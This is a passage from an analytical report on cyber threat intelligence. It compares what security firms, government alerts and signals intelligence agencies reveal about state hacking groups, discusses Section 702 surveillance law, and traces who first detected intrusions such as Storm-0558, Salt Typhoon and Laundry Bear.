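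By itself, the 13% doesn't prove much. It would be too low only if civil society makes up more than 13% of victims, and nobody knows the true share. The independent reports can't settle that, because their publishers set out to study civil society. (Deibert runs the best known of them, Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto.)

The individual cases are more persuasive. The security company SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in a 2016 campaign by the Russian group APT28 belonged to civil society, second only to the military at 41%. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two made it a priority. Another company, Trend Micro, reported in 2018 that hackers known as Tropic Trooper were interested in governments, healthcare, transport and high-tech industry. The report's list of indicators included a domain posing as a Tibetan news site, but the report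 didn't discuss Tibetans. Trend Micro apparently either missed the domain's significance or didn't think it worth discussing.

In a third case, Citizen Lab found a campaign against Tibetan activists that it thought had cost about $1,000 to run. No firm published anything about it. The firms may not have seen it, since the victims were unlikely to be their customers.

Subscribers may get a more balanced picture than the public does. In the paid reports that Bouwman and colleagues examined, civil society was the third most common subject, after government and finance. Their study used different categories and included international organisations, so the two studies' figures can't be compared directly. Still, the ranking suggests that some of the neglect of civil society in public reports comes from firms' choices about what to publish. Suarez-Roman and colleagues also found marked biases by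 region and industry in their much larger collection of public reports.

### Firms against governments in public

The studies so far compare firms with each other or with academics. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, August 2026) includes governments. It reports how often different public sources covered 54 confirmed attacks between 2010 and 2024 on power companies, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

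The design comes from medicine, where researchers compare patients with healthy people. The 12 controls, which play the part of the healthy people, were mostly serious software flaws with no harm reported in the following 180 days. A source that warns about everything will cover many controls as well as many attacks.

| Public source | Attacks covered, of 54 | Controls covered, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
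| Research published by security firms | 42 (78%) | 4 |
| Alerts from US-CERT, a US government warning service | 15 (28%) | 0 |
| The US government's database of software flaws | 11 (20%) | 11 |

US-CERT and its counterparts in Ukraine and several US-allied countries together covered 39% of the attacks. The firms did even better on the 17 attacks by states, covering 16 of them (94%), and US-CERT covered the other one.

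The gap between the firms and the governments is real but smaller than it looks, because the firms' score combines the public work of more than a dozen companies and the governments' 39% leaves out the joint advisories that CISA issues with other agencies, which the study categorized separately. The study also included only attacks that left at least one public trace on or before the day of the attack, so the percentages don't apply to attacks in general.

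The definition of "covered" is also generous. A report on the DarkSide ransomware gang counted as coverage of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, although it came out 270 days before the attack and couldn't have named the company as a victim. Reports published after an attack also counted, but excluding them lowers the firms' score only from 78% to 74%.

The lead times need similar care. Among signals that appeared on or before the day of an attack, the median lead time was 23 days. The study credits both Microsoft and a government advisory with 259 days' warning of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to get into position inside infrastructure networks. But the "attack date" is the date of a later US advisory, and by then the campaign had been running for years and the hackers had long been inside the networks.

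Emeksiz and colleagues didn't buy any paid feeds. They suggest that these would have added little, citing the 2.5 to 4.0% overlap from 2020. But such a low overlap seems to support the opposite conclusion, since a customer who buys a second paid feed gets almost entirely new indicators. Neither study tested whether those indicators would have helped with the 54 attacks.

### How much the public record holds on each group

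Saha and colleagues measured how much detail the reports give on the techniques that testers need, which coverage figures don't show. They looked for behaviour that the catalogues link to only one group. In MITRE's catalogue, 34% of groups had a technique of their own and 73% had software of their own. In Malpedia, which covers many obscure groups, only 24% had their own software. Even after the researchers combined both catalogues and added software flaws and further techniques from the underlying reports, 64% of groups had nothing distinctive.

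Hackers may in fact behave alike. At least 79 groups get victims to open a malicious file, and 46 use the same free tool for stealing passwords. But gaps in the record are also part of the reason. MITRE lists 839 techniques and links 388 of them to no group. It lists APT28 as the only group that floods networks with traffic to knock them offline, though this attack is very common.

Some of the missing detail had already been published. The researchers looked for technique code numbers in the 920 reports that MITRE cites. Only 122 reports contained any, but those mentioned 470 techniques, more than the 451 that MITRE links to all its groups combined.

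A tester can therefore copy the common steps of an intrusion from public sources. Copying a particular group is harder, unless it is one of the few with many reports. Groups may still differ in how they combine common techniques, because for a typical pair of groups in MITRE's catalogue, only about 6% of the techniques recorded for either group are recorded for both. Sparse records could again be making the groups look more different than they are.

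### Private holdings and secret ones

The studies of published and paid reporting give fairly firm evidence that no single firm comes close to listing everything a group uses, but that the firms' public research together mentions most of the attacks that become publicly known. Neither result measures how much firms keep to themselves.

Security firms keep some of their data out of their reports. The customers whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed could typically ask a firm's analysts about ten questions a year, and the analysts would search the firm's own data for answers that weren't in any report. Two firms with a 3% overlap in their feeds might have a much larger overlap in their telemetry. Researchers would need both firms' telemetry to check, but the firms are rivals and the data describes the insides of their customers' networks. The escrow service that Guerrero-Saade proposed for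 comparing evidence could count the matches.

Intelligence agencies offer even less to measure. The 39% in the study by Emeksiz and colleagues measures how often governments warn the public. An agency that knew about one of the 54 attacks in advance but stayed silent to protect its source scores the same as one that knew nothing.

In principle, an agency and a firm would make a better pair for capture-recapture than two firms. The agency watches the hackers and the firm watches the victims, so their detections should be closer to independent. But the agency would have to share a list of the operations it knows about, and someone would have to remove every case in which one had tipped off the other.

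## What does signals intelligence reveal about state hackers, and where is it blind?

Security firms mostly have to infer what happens in state hackers' offices, but intelligence agencies can sometimes observe it directly. The agencies may see the tools, faces and orders of the hackers they have chosen to watch and managed to reach, but not those of others.

### Watching from the other end

In the turbine case, an agency could watch at several points between the victim and the contractor's office.

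The least intrusive source is the traffic itself. If the stolen drawings cross a cable that the agency taps, on the way to a rented server or from that server to the hacker, the agency can copy them without touching anybody's machine. Hackers often pass stolen files through a chain of servers in different countries to hide where the files end up. But *Walking in your enemy's shadow* (Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, 2017) points out that every extra server gives an agency another chance to intercept them. One cable can carry the traffic of many groups, so interception does best on the first of the five yardsticks, the number of operations seen. It can also give early warning if the agency recognises the traffic in time.

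Encryption limits what signals intelligence can reveal. *NSA Summaries*, by Christopher Parsons, a researcher formerly at Citizen Lab, summarises the NSA files that the contractor Edward Snowden leaked. It reports that, according to one presentation from 2010 or later, encryption defeated most attempts to track networks of hijacked computers.

The agency could also break into the control server. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu think that hackers, despite their skill at breaking into computers, often watch their own servers no better than anyone else does. From inside, an agency can copy the stolen files, which reveal the victims, and the tools that the hackers have stored for later use. The tools show the hackers' techniques in detail, and new ones give the agency warning before any victim has received an email.

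The hacker's own computer is harder to reach but reveals more. It may hold private email, chats with colleagues and the officer's instructions, so it is the best technical source on the hackers' identities, orders and plans. A human source inside the contractor's office could supply the same information, and might also explain why the ministry wants turbines. Allied services can pass on any of this, but they may not disclose how they learned it, which makes their reports hard to check.

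Intelligence agencies use the term "fourth-party collection" for getting into foreign hackers' operations to learn about the hackers or take what they have stolen. In Guerrero-Saade and Raiu's numbering, the first party is the agency itself, the second is its allies, and the third is companies such as internet providers that help, knowingly or not. A leaked NSA presentation from after May 2011 also lists ways the agency could use this access to take over machines the hackers had infected and reuse their tools to avoid writing new ones.

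Agencies also see some of what security firms see. In a project called CAMBERDADA, the NSA intercepted emails to antivirus companies and collected about ten suspicious attachments a day, according to Parsons. Another leaked presentation describes how error reports sent to Microsoft after Windows computers crashed sometimes showed that foreign hackers had infected the machine.

### A camera in the corridor

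In the summer of 2014, a hacker at the Dutch intelligence service AIVD got into a computer network in a university building beside Red Square in Moscow. The people working there, usually about ten of them, turned out to be APT29, also known as Cozy Bear, a Russian group that other agencies and security firms had hunted for years. The AIVD's team then got into the security camera in the corridor outside and used it to photograph everyone who came in. The team compared the pictures with those of known Russian spies and concluded that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, ran the group.

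That account comes from de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, which also describes an attack on the US State Department that November. The Dutch alerted the NSA's liaison officer in The Hague. For 24 hours, they told American teams where the hackers' control servers were, and the teams cut the hackers off from one after another. The Americans eventually won, but by then the hackers had used the department's network to send a convincing email to someone at the White House, and the password they got in return let them in there too.

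In 2015 the AIVD watched the group break into the Democratic Party's systems and again warned the Americans, who took months to understand the warning. The hackers were not stopped in time, even though the AIVD could watch them live.

The evidence for all this comes from the press. De Volkskrant relied on six anonymous American and Dutch sources, and the AIVD declined to comment. Courthouse News reported that the Dutch interior minister would say only that she was happy to have good security services. Richard Ledgett, then the NSA's deputy director, supported one part of the account in March 2017, when he said publicly that the agency could see how the attackers were changing their methods. American media, citing intelligence services, credited this ability to a "western ally".

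De Volkskrant writes that American officials leaked eagerly because they wanted to prove Russian interference that President Trump refused to acknowledge. That motive doesn't make the story false, but nobody has the same reason to leak the many attempts that presumably failed. The newspaper also calls the Dutch success something of a fluke.

In official publications, intelligence agencies tend to state firmly who is responsible without explaining how they know. The AIVD states on its website that intelligence from the two Dutch services shows Russian state hackers spying through internet-connected cameras in the Netherlands, Ukraine and other countries. It also gives advice on reducing the risk, but readers have to accept the intelligence without being able to check it.

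### From a "tenuous" link to the team leader's machine

In 2006, American investigators looked into intrusions by a set of Chinese hackers they called Byzantine Hades. Registration records for four of the hackers' domains suggested a link to a Chinese military unit in Chengdu, but a leaked US cable described the link as "tenuous" (The Washington Times, 2011). A security firm could have found the same records and reached the same weak conclusion.

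Three years later the NSA had much better evidence. *Der Spiegel* published Snowden's files on the subject in January 2015 with *The Digital Arms Race*, an article by Appelbaum, Gibson and colleagues. According to Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* (2015), an NSA unit noticed in 2009 that hackers had stolen data about Defense Department workers, and traced the attack to a command centre at an internet address in Asia. The Washington Free Beacon reported that in late October 2009 the agency got into a virtual machine linked to the Third Department of the Chinese military's General Staff, China's counterpart to the NSA.

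Parsons summarises a presentation from June 2010 that seems to describe the same machine. The NSA believed that its user led a team within Byzantine Hades, which had stolen more than 2,500 files from two defence contractors. Access to this machine gave the agency information on at least four of the five yardsticks, including whom the team planned to attack next, stolen data, new tools and their source code, and enough personal information to profile the probable leader.

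It told the NSA much less about how many operations China was running in total. Another leaked slide, undated, lists more than 30,000 attacks (including over 500 serious intrusions into Defense Department systems), at least 600,000 compromised user accounts, and 50 terabytes of stolen data. Figures like these presumably came from the victims' side again, through inspections of the damaged American networks.

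Leaked documents are in some ways better evidence than anonymous officials, because the NSA wrote these for its own staff and didn't expect the public to read them. But the presenters were describing a success to colleagues, and some details are blacked out in the published versions. China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as groundless.

### Inside North Korea before the Sony attack

The NSA began breaking into North Korean networks in 2010, according to The New York Times' *N.S.A. Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say* (2015). It went through the Chinese networks that connect North Korea to the outside world and through connections in Malaysia that North Korean hackers favoured. South Korea and other allies helped. At first the Americans were interested mainly in the nuclear programme and the leadership. The hackers became the main target after an attack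 in 2013 knocked out almost 50,000 computers and servers at South Korean banks and broadcasters.

Two American officials told the *Times* that the NSA should have been able to see the first malicious emails arrive in September 2014 at Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. But the emails looked ordinary. The hackers stole an administrator's password, spent two months mapping Sony's systems, and began destroying them on 24 November. Newser reported that officials had told NBC the monitoring gave no advance warning.

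Earlier that month James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had dined in Pyongyang with the general he later held responsible, and did not mention Sony. His spokesman said Clapper was there only to free two imprisoned Americans, so his silence doesn't prove that he knew nothing.

The same access worked very well for attribution. It helped persuade President Obama to blame North Korea, and one senior military official said that Obama "had no doubt". In public, the FBI's director, James Comey, offered only the weaker argument that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide and had connected directly from internet addresses that only North Koreans used. Sceptics replied that hackers could fake this. Comey said there was other evidence that he couldn't discuss, and if the *Times* is right, it was much stronger than the evidence the sceptics criticised.

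Comey and the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, both publicly blamed North Korea, so the attribution is official. The account of the NSA's access comes from press reports based on anonymous officials, experts briefed afterwards and one leaked document. CNN's *NSA hacking since 2010 led U.S. to blame North Korea* (2015) repeats this account but cites the *Times* and its sources, so it is not independent confirmation.

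Some of South Korea's help may have been involuntary. Parsons summarises an internal forum in which NSA staff discussed whether the agency had ever done "fifth-party collection", which means spying on hackers who are themselves spying on other hackers. They mentioned that the NSA had targeted South Korea's hacking operations, and that South Korea had malware on some North Korean officials' devices.

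### When one service watches another

If the agency copies the turbine thieves' malware from their server and uses it against a target of its own, a security firm that finds it there will probably recognize the code and wrongly add the case to the thieves' activity cluster. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, both then at Kaspersky, worried about this because analysts rely so heavily on shared code to group intrusions.

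Shared servers cause similar confusion. In spring 2016, two groups that Kaspersky calls DarkHotel and ScarCruft used the same hacked website within weeks of each other, and Kaspersky's researchers and others took them for one group. They later told the two apart by their methods and victims. One sent malicious emails, mostly to Chinese victims, while the other planted its attacks on websites and concentrated on South Korea. ScarCruft may have been watching DarkHotel and broken into the site after it, but the researchers couldn't be sure.

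Kaspersky also found possible signs that somebody was spying on hackers. In March 2014, somebody briefly added an invisible image, one pixel wide, to the web page that a group called Crouching Yeti used to run its malware. Whenever the hackers logged in, their browser would fetch the image from a machine in China and reveal something about them. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu think the Chinese address was a crude attempt to frame somebody else. On a server belonging to another group, NetTraveler, they found a backdoor that the group didn't need. It didn't require a password, so anyone else who found it could have used it.

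These traces are ambiguous, and a service that only intercepts traffic leaves none. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu consider campaigns that are deceptions to be extreme cases, but argue that a firm with evidence from computers alone can't rule them out, whereas an agency that also has human sources and intercepted messages might.

Signals intelligence agencies can read what hackers steal and still not know who the hackers are. Around 2012, the British, Canadian and American agencies were collecting email that unknown hackers had stolen from Indian diplomats, Tibetan and Uighur activists and others. The hackers had sorted the email by victim. Parsons writes that the agencies thought a state was behind the hacking but could not work out which one.

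A server may also have more than one intruder. If the turbine contractor were spying on another country's hackers, its server would hold files those hackers had stolen, and an agency watching the contractor could blame it for thefts it didn't commit. Agencies also get ideas about whom to spy on from the foreign services they watch, which saves them a lot of research. But their view of a region may then reflect another government's interests.

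Hackers who share a victim also risk exposure, because a more careless intruder can attract investigators who then find the others. Kaspersky discovered the Equation Group while investigating a computer in the Middle East that held malware from six different groups.

### What US law lets the NSA collect

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, is one of the two sets of rules that matter most here. It is the general charter for American intelligence agencies. It covers most spying on foreigners abroad and doesn't require a court order for each target. Breaking into a control server in Malaysia or a workstation in Pyongyang would normally fall under it.

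Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers collection with the compelled help of American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote procedures and submitted them to a special court, which could approve them for up to a year. The government could then direct American providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners it reasonably believed to be abroad, without a separate order for each person. If the turbine contractor used an American email service, the NSA could have read the account this way.

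Such a power could help against hackers because they rent American servers and open American accounts to make their traffic look less suspicious. A victim's logs show only the rented server's address, but the company that owns the server may be able to tell who has been logging in and from where.

Experts disagree about how much difference Section 702 makes. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) calls it one of the most critical surveillance powers. But supporters and critics can't agree on what the published numbers show, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026). A list of hackers caught with its help wouldn't show how much difference it makes, because the agencies might have caught some of them without it, through individual court orders or break-ins abroad.

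Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties organisation, is among the law's best-known critics. In *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, Goitein (2026) argues that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans. When an American writes to a foreign target, the message ends up in the collected data, which agencies can then search. Hacking makes this worse, because a hacker's traffic is full of data stolen from other people. By following the turbine thieves, the NSA would collect the company's drawings, and perhaps its employees' email. The victims may not benefit from this collection. Parsons found that the agencies reading the activists' stolen mail discussed alerting Indian and European officials, but not the activists.

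Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reported that Congress extended the law by six weeks in April. The court had already approved another year of collection in March. Under the law's transition rules, that approval stays valid until it expires, so providers must still comply. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, gives the end date as March 2027.

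Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk" but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could easily remove.

If Congress does nothing before the approval runs out, the government will generally need a court order for each target whose data it wants from an American provider, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. It should be able to show this for an officer in a foreign military. This could be harder for contractors like those at i-Soon, who sometimes worked without being told to. The government can still break into systems abroad under the executive order.

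In November 2026 the attorney general and the heads of the intelligence community and the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some members wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November that was undecided. Opponents want agencies to get a warrant before they search the data for information about Americans. They also object to the timing. Baratta (2026) writes in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the Democratic majority that takes over in January would probably reform the law. Privacy advocates told Sledge (2026), for *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that renewing it before then would defy the voters.

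### The server in Virginia

The turbine case shows the "blind spot" that General Nakasone described to senators in March 2021, three months after the SolarWinds discovery. The hacker connects from abroad to the rented server in Virginia, which then connects to the turbine maker in, say, Ohio. To anyone watching the turbine maker's traffic from outside, the second connection looks like ordinary traffic between two American companies. It never leaves the country, so the NSA may not freely monitor it.

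The connection from abroad to the Virginia server does cross the border, where the NSA has some power to look for it. The Intercept (2015), citing the *New York Times* and ProPublica, reported that in 2012 the Justice Department allowed the NSA to search international internet traffic for addresses and patterns that it could tie to foreign governments' hackers. Once the agency knows that a foreigner abroad is using the server, it may be able to demand the provider's help under Section 702. The FBI can also go to a court. American law still makes it much easier to follow a known hacker than to discover an unknown one, because all of these methods require someone to have noticed the server already. The hacker can also rent another server the next day.

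Civil-liberties critics have good reason to resist the obvious remedy, which is to let the NSA watch domestic networks itself. The government secretly widened the NSA's monitoring in 2012, and the public learned about it three years later from a leak. According to the leaked documents, the agency also wanted to pursue hackers it could not connect to any foreign government. A search for state hackers on American networks would be hard to confine to them, because the agency can't tell who they are until it has looked. Goitein thinks the safeguards on the existing law have already failed to protect Americans.

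Security firms can see some of what the NSA cannot. A firm with software on the turbine maker's machines can see the connection from Virginia arrive without any surveillance powers. Nakasone's testimony therefore supports cooperation with firms as much as it supports new powers.

### Targets nobody chose, and access that ends

Agencies don't watch everybody, even abroad, where the law gives them much more freedom. Before going after a group's servers, an agency will ask whether it already has a suitable tool or a stolen password, or an ally with access. If the answers are even slightly discouraging, Guerrero-Saade and Raiu expect it to drop a target that is desirable but not critical. A minor contractor that steals turbine drawings could easily fall into that category until it steals something important enough to make it a priority. The NSA spent about three years inside North Korean networks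 before the country's hackers became its main interest there.

Analysts may never look at much of what an agency collects. According to Parsons, the NSA designed one of its systems for detecting hijacked computers to record everything its sensors picked up but to raise an alert only when the activity seemed relevant and urgent. This is sensible because analysts would otherwise get more alerts than they could handle, but it works badly against hackers who look unremarkable at first, as the ones who attacked Sony did. Some traffic also never becomes readable. In an August 2009 plan, NSA engineers proposed holding certain encrypted traffic for 15 minutes while other systems looked for the key.

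An agency may also understand a threat well but not warn the victim. A warning to the turbine maker could reveal to the contractor that someone has broken into its server. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu predict that agencies that prioritise spying over defence will usually protect their access and let the attack go ahead. Such an agency would do well on every measure without making the victim any safer.

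Access rarely lasts. De Volkskrant reported that the Dutch had theirs for between one and two and a half years. Something as minor as a new firewall can end access, and so can publicity. The Dutch services were furious when American officials told reporters about the "western ally", and became more cautious about what they shared with Washington.

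## Who found the major state intrusions first?

Agencies can know about an intrusion and keep quiet, and firms can miss one because the victim isn't a customer. Case histories show how this works in practice, but only if "finding" an intrusion means the same thing in each one, because the first person to notice something odd is often not the first to understand it or to tell the public.

### Five questions for each case

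The same five questions can be put to every intrusion.

- Who had the first lead? This means the earliest known sighting that made somebody investigate, even if they had no idea who was responsible.
- What data produced the lead?
- How long had the hackers been active by then?
- What did others add?
- Who named the culprit?

Two categories, security firms and intelligence agencies, are too few for sorting who found an intrusion first. Governments also employ people who guard networks, such as CISA's threat hunters, who search systems for hackers that alarms missed. They work from the victims' side with much the same evidence as a security firm, so they should be counted separately from intelligence agencies. Victims who find hackers in their own logs also need their own category.

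Mandiant's 2013 report on APT1 and the FBI's 2023 operation against Snake, a piece of Russian espionage malware, are famous but provide little evidence under this rule. People remember the report because a company publicly tied a hacking group to the Chinese army, and the operation because it disrupted the malware. But a report or takedown can come years after someone first noticed the hackers, and doesn't by itself show who that was.

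We know a little more about who found the SolarWinds intrusion first. FireEye, a security firm, gave the first public account, and General Nakasone's testimony about a "blind spot" makes it unlikely that the NSA had been watching all along.

### An alarm called Big Yellow Taxi

The best-documented discovery is that of Storm-0558, the Chinese group that stole American officials' email from Microsoft's servers in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts set up to study major incidents, interviewed 20 organisations about it. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) credits the State Department's own security staff with discovering the intrusion.

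The department had paid for a premium Microsoft licence that included an extra log, which records what opens each mailbox. Its staff listed the applications that normally opened mailboxes and wrote a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to alert them when access departed from the usual pattern. On 15 June 2023 they noticed odd access to the mail system, and the next day, a Friday, the rule raised several alerts. It had given false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but they looked into it and called Microsoft that day.

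The hackers had somehow obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft uses such keys to sign the token it issues when a user logs in, and the mail server lets in anyone who presents a token with a valid signature. Anyone with the key can therefore sign their own tokens and skip the login. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government mailboxes too. The hackers read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

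Microsoft, despite its trillions of daily signals, had not noticed that someone else was using its key. CISA threat hunters were already inside the State Department on a routine visit, but the department's own detection rule triggered the alarm.

The earliest known access was on 15 May, a month before the discovery, but the board heard that the break-in may have begun earlier. Microsoft's standard logs went back 30 days, and 30 days before the alerts is 17 May, so the 15 May date may only reflect how far back the records went.

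After the State Department raised the alarm, Microsoft and the government each did things the department couldn't have done. Microsoft cancelled the key, so any further use of it had to be by the hackers, and searched its logs for the other victims, most of whom only Microsoft could have identified. It also recognised the hackers' servers and attributed the theft to Storm-0558. The government served a legal demand on the American company that had rented a server to the hackers, and by 21 June it had a copy of the server's disk, which led the State Department to another compromised mailbox.

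Victims without the premium log fared worse. The Commerce Department, whose secretary was among the victims, learned about the theft from Microsoft a week after the State Department's call. Microsoft first told it that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but logs later showed that they had been there on 6 June. The department couldn't check for itself, because Microsoft could switch on the extra logging but couldn't recreate entries it had never collected. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice and spent two days gathering victims' devices, on the mistaken theory that the hackers were stealing tokens from them.

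CISA later simulated the email theft and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the premium log, so any customer who had the log could in principle have caught them. Few customers had it, and the board heard that few of them examined it in detail.

### A sighting under another name

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese group that broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) dates the first media reports to early October 2024. According to Cybersecurity Dive, US officials said the campaign had by then gone unnoticed for months and may have been running for up to two years.

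In January 2025 Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, revealed that the agency's threat hunters had already found the same hackers inside federal networks. This discovery and tips from industry enabled law enforcement to get copies of servers the hackers had rented, Easterly wrote in CISA's *Strengthening America's Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats*. The copies showed how far the campaign reached, and the government used them to warn victims.

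CISA had an early lead on the hackers but only later connected it to the telecoms. "We saw it as a separate campaign, called another goofy cyber name," Easterly said at a public event, quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks*.

It is hard to say how early the sighting was. CyberScoop's headline places it before the hackers got into the telecoms, while Cybersecurity Dive places it before anyone discovered that they had. The second version is safer, since the telecom campaign may already have been two years old. Easterly gave no date for the sighting and didn't say which companies had sent tips, or when, so one of them may have been just as early. The statement was also partly promotion for CISA, with a long tribute from a congressman. But it admitted that the agency had filed the hackers under the wrong name, which CISA would probably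 have left out if it only wanted to boast.

The same statement credits CISA's hunters with finding Volt Typhoon in infrastructure networks and helping to remove it, but not with finding it first. Emeksiz and colleagues credit Microsoft and a government advisory with equally early public warnings, so it is unclear who found Volt Typhoon first.

### When a firm's records convinced the spies

WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, locked computers and demanded payment, so its victims knew at once that they had been attacked. Finding out who had released it was harder.

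Tonya Ugoretz, then head of the government's cyber intelligence centre, described the case at a conference covered in The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Threat Intelligence*. Security companies soon said with some confidence that North Koreans were responsible. The intelligence agencies suspected the same but were less sure.

The evidence that changed this came from a quirk in the malware. Each copy tried to contact a particular web address and decided from the response whether to go on spreading, so anyone monitoring traffic to that address could see each newly infected machine. One company that monitored global networks could search its records for the earliest attempt, which showed when the attack began and, in effect, who the first victim was. It passed this to the Department of Homeland Security. Ugoretz's centre heard about it and got permission to share it with the intelligence agencies, which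 combined it with what they had. The White House then blamed North Korea with high confidence.

This account calls for some caution because it presents Ugoretz's own centre as a helpful go-between. Still, Ugoretz, an intelligence official, publicly conceded that companies had been surer of the culprit than the agencies, and that a company's data "really made the difference".

### Laundry Bear: two tips and a police hack

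In September 2024 hackers stole the work contact details of Dutch police staff. The police blamed a state the following month (Paganini, 2025, *Russia-linked APT Laundry Bear linked to 2024 Dutch Police attack*). The two Dutch intelligence services investigated and found a Russian group that nobody had described before, which they named Laundry Bear. They told parliament that the group had gone undetected until the police hack (The Moscow Times, 2025, *Pro-Russian Hackers Broke Into Police and NATO Networks, Dutch Intel Says*).

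The services published a warning on 27 May 2025, which the Dutch government summarised in Digital Government's *Learn from Laundry Bear* (2025). Microsoft published its own findings the same day, calling the group Void Blizzard and thanking the Dutch services and the FBI for their help. Microsoft's *New Russia-affiliated actor Void Blizzard targets critical sectors for espionage* (2025) traces the group's activity to at least April 2024, five months before the police hack. The hackers mostly used stolen passwords and login tokens, probably bought from criminals, and then copied email and files in bulk.

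The Dutch may not have been the first to find the group, although the public record suggested for a year that they were. In June 2026 the FBI (2026) told a court that a foreign partner and a US company had tipped it off about an "emerging cyber threat group" that was targeting several American companies. According to CyberScoop's *Russian national charged in connection with Void Blizzard espionage campaign*, the tips arrived in June and July 2024, which would mean that at least two parties had noticed the hackers before the Dutch police lost any data.

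The FBI did not identify either of them. The foreign partner could be a Dutch service, though that would not fit well with what parliament heard. It could also be another country whose discovery the Dutch government never learned of. Or the early tips may have described odd logins that nobody had yet linked to a single group. In any of these cases, the first known leads came from a government and a firm, and the public can't tell which was earlier by a few days or weeks.

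The FBI used the tips, information from victims and legal demands for records to confirm intrusions at 11 American companies. It believes these are only a fraction of the total. It also accused a Russian, Denis Obrezko, of buying a server and domains for the campaign. The hackers connected to victims through an American proxy service, often from addresses near the target, where the NSA can see the least.

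### The beehive, 2026

Laundry Bear also attacked organisations that use Zimbra, a webmail system, in a campaign that began in July 2025 and became public in 2026. The victim only had to open an email for code hidden in it to run in the browser. The code copied the last 90 days of mail and the organisation's address book, and created an extra password that let the hackers return. The attacks exploited a flaw then unknown to Zimbra's maker, which fixed it in November 2025.

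Proofpoint's *TA488 Targets Zimbra Mailservers with Half-Click Exploits* describes how the company, which filters email for its customers, noticed the attacks in September 2025. Proofpoint first gave the hackers a temporary label, then later suspected they were Void Blizzard because they chose similar targets and registered domains in similar ways. Its own data wasn't enough for high confidence, but American officials confirmed the link.

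Another company, Seqrite, published before Proofpoint. In March 2026 it documented an attack on Ukraine's hydrology agency, which turned out to be a small part of the campaign, according to Securonix's *Laundry Bear's Half-Click Zimbra Exploit*. Proofpoint had written a rule for detecting the emails by 15 January but released its report in July, together with a government advisory. Anyone going by publication dates would credit Seqrite with the discovery, although Proofpoint had noticed the attacks earlier.

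The NSA and FBI advisory *Russian State-Supported Cyber Actors Conduct Phishing Campaign Targeting Users of Zimbra* (2026), co-signed by agencies from 15 other countries, shows how different an operation can look from the hackers' side. Proofpoint made up the name ZimReaper for the malware it found in the emails, but the NSA and FBI know that the hackers call their tool *Ulej*, Russian for "beehive". They also describe the software on the hackers' own servers, called Flowerbed, including a component named Gardener that checks whether everything is running. They don't explain how they learned this. An agency could have broken into a server, but a disk copied under a court order might have held most of the same details.

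The two sides also disagreed about whether the campaign was over. Proofpoint had seen nothing from the group since February 2026 and connected this to Seqrite's report, after which the hackers abandoned servers they had used for months. The agencies wrote in July that the attacks were continuing, and so did Unit 42, which had been tracking them separately.

Unit 42 and Proofpoint list the same nine domains for the hackers' servers. That is far more agreement than Bouwman and colleagues found between two paid feeds. Perhaps these hackers reused their domains enough for each company to find them all. But Proofpoint worked with American officials, and Unit 42 shared its findings with other companies in an industry alliance, so the lists may partly draw on shared data. Neither company's report shows who found which domain first.

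The Dutch services co-signed the advisory even though the campaign had no Dutch victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian hacker group known as Laundry Bear hacks Zimbra mail servers* (2026). They may have contributed intelligence from elsewhere or signed because they had named the group, so signing an advisory doesn't show that an agency discovered the campaign.

### The cases side by side

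| Case | First known lead | Evidence | Hackers active for | What others added | Who named the hackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | The victims | Locked computers | Hardly any time | A firm's traffic records, then the agencies' analysis | Firms, then the White House |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | A customer, the State Department | Its own mailbox log | A month or more | Microsoft found other victims; the government copied a server | Microsoft |
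| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | CISA's hunters, perhaps alongside firms | A search of federal networks | Up to two years in the telecoms | Tips from industry; copies of servers | US officials, after press reports |
| Laundry Bear, 2024 | A foreign partner and a US firm | Not public | Two or three months, on CyberScoop's dates | The Dutch inquiry, Microsoft's data, FBI legal demands | The Dutch services and Microsoft |
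| Laundry Bear's Zimbra attacks, 2025–26 | Proofpoint | Malicious emails | About two months | Details of the hackers' servers; confirmation of the group | The NSA, FBI and allies, with Proofpoint |

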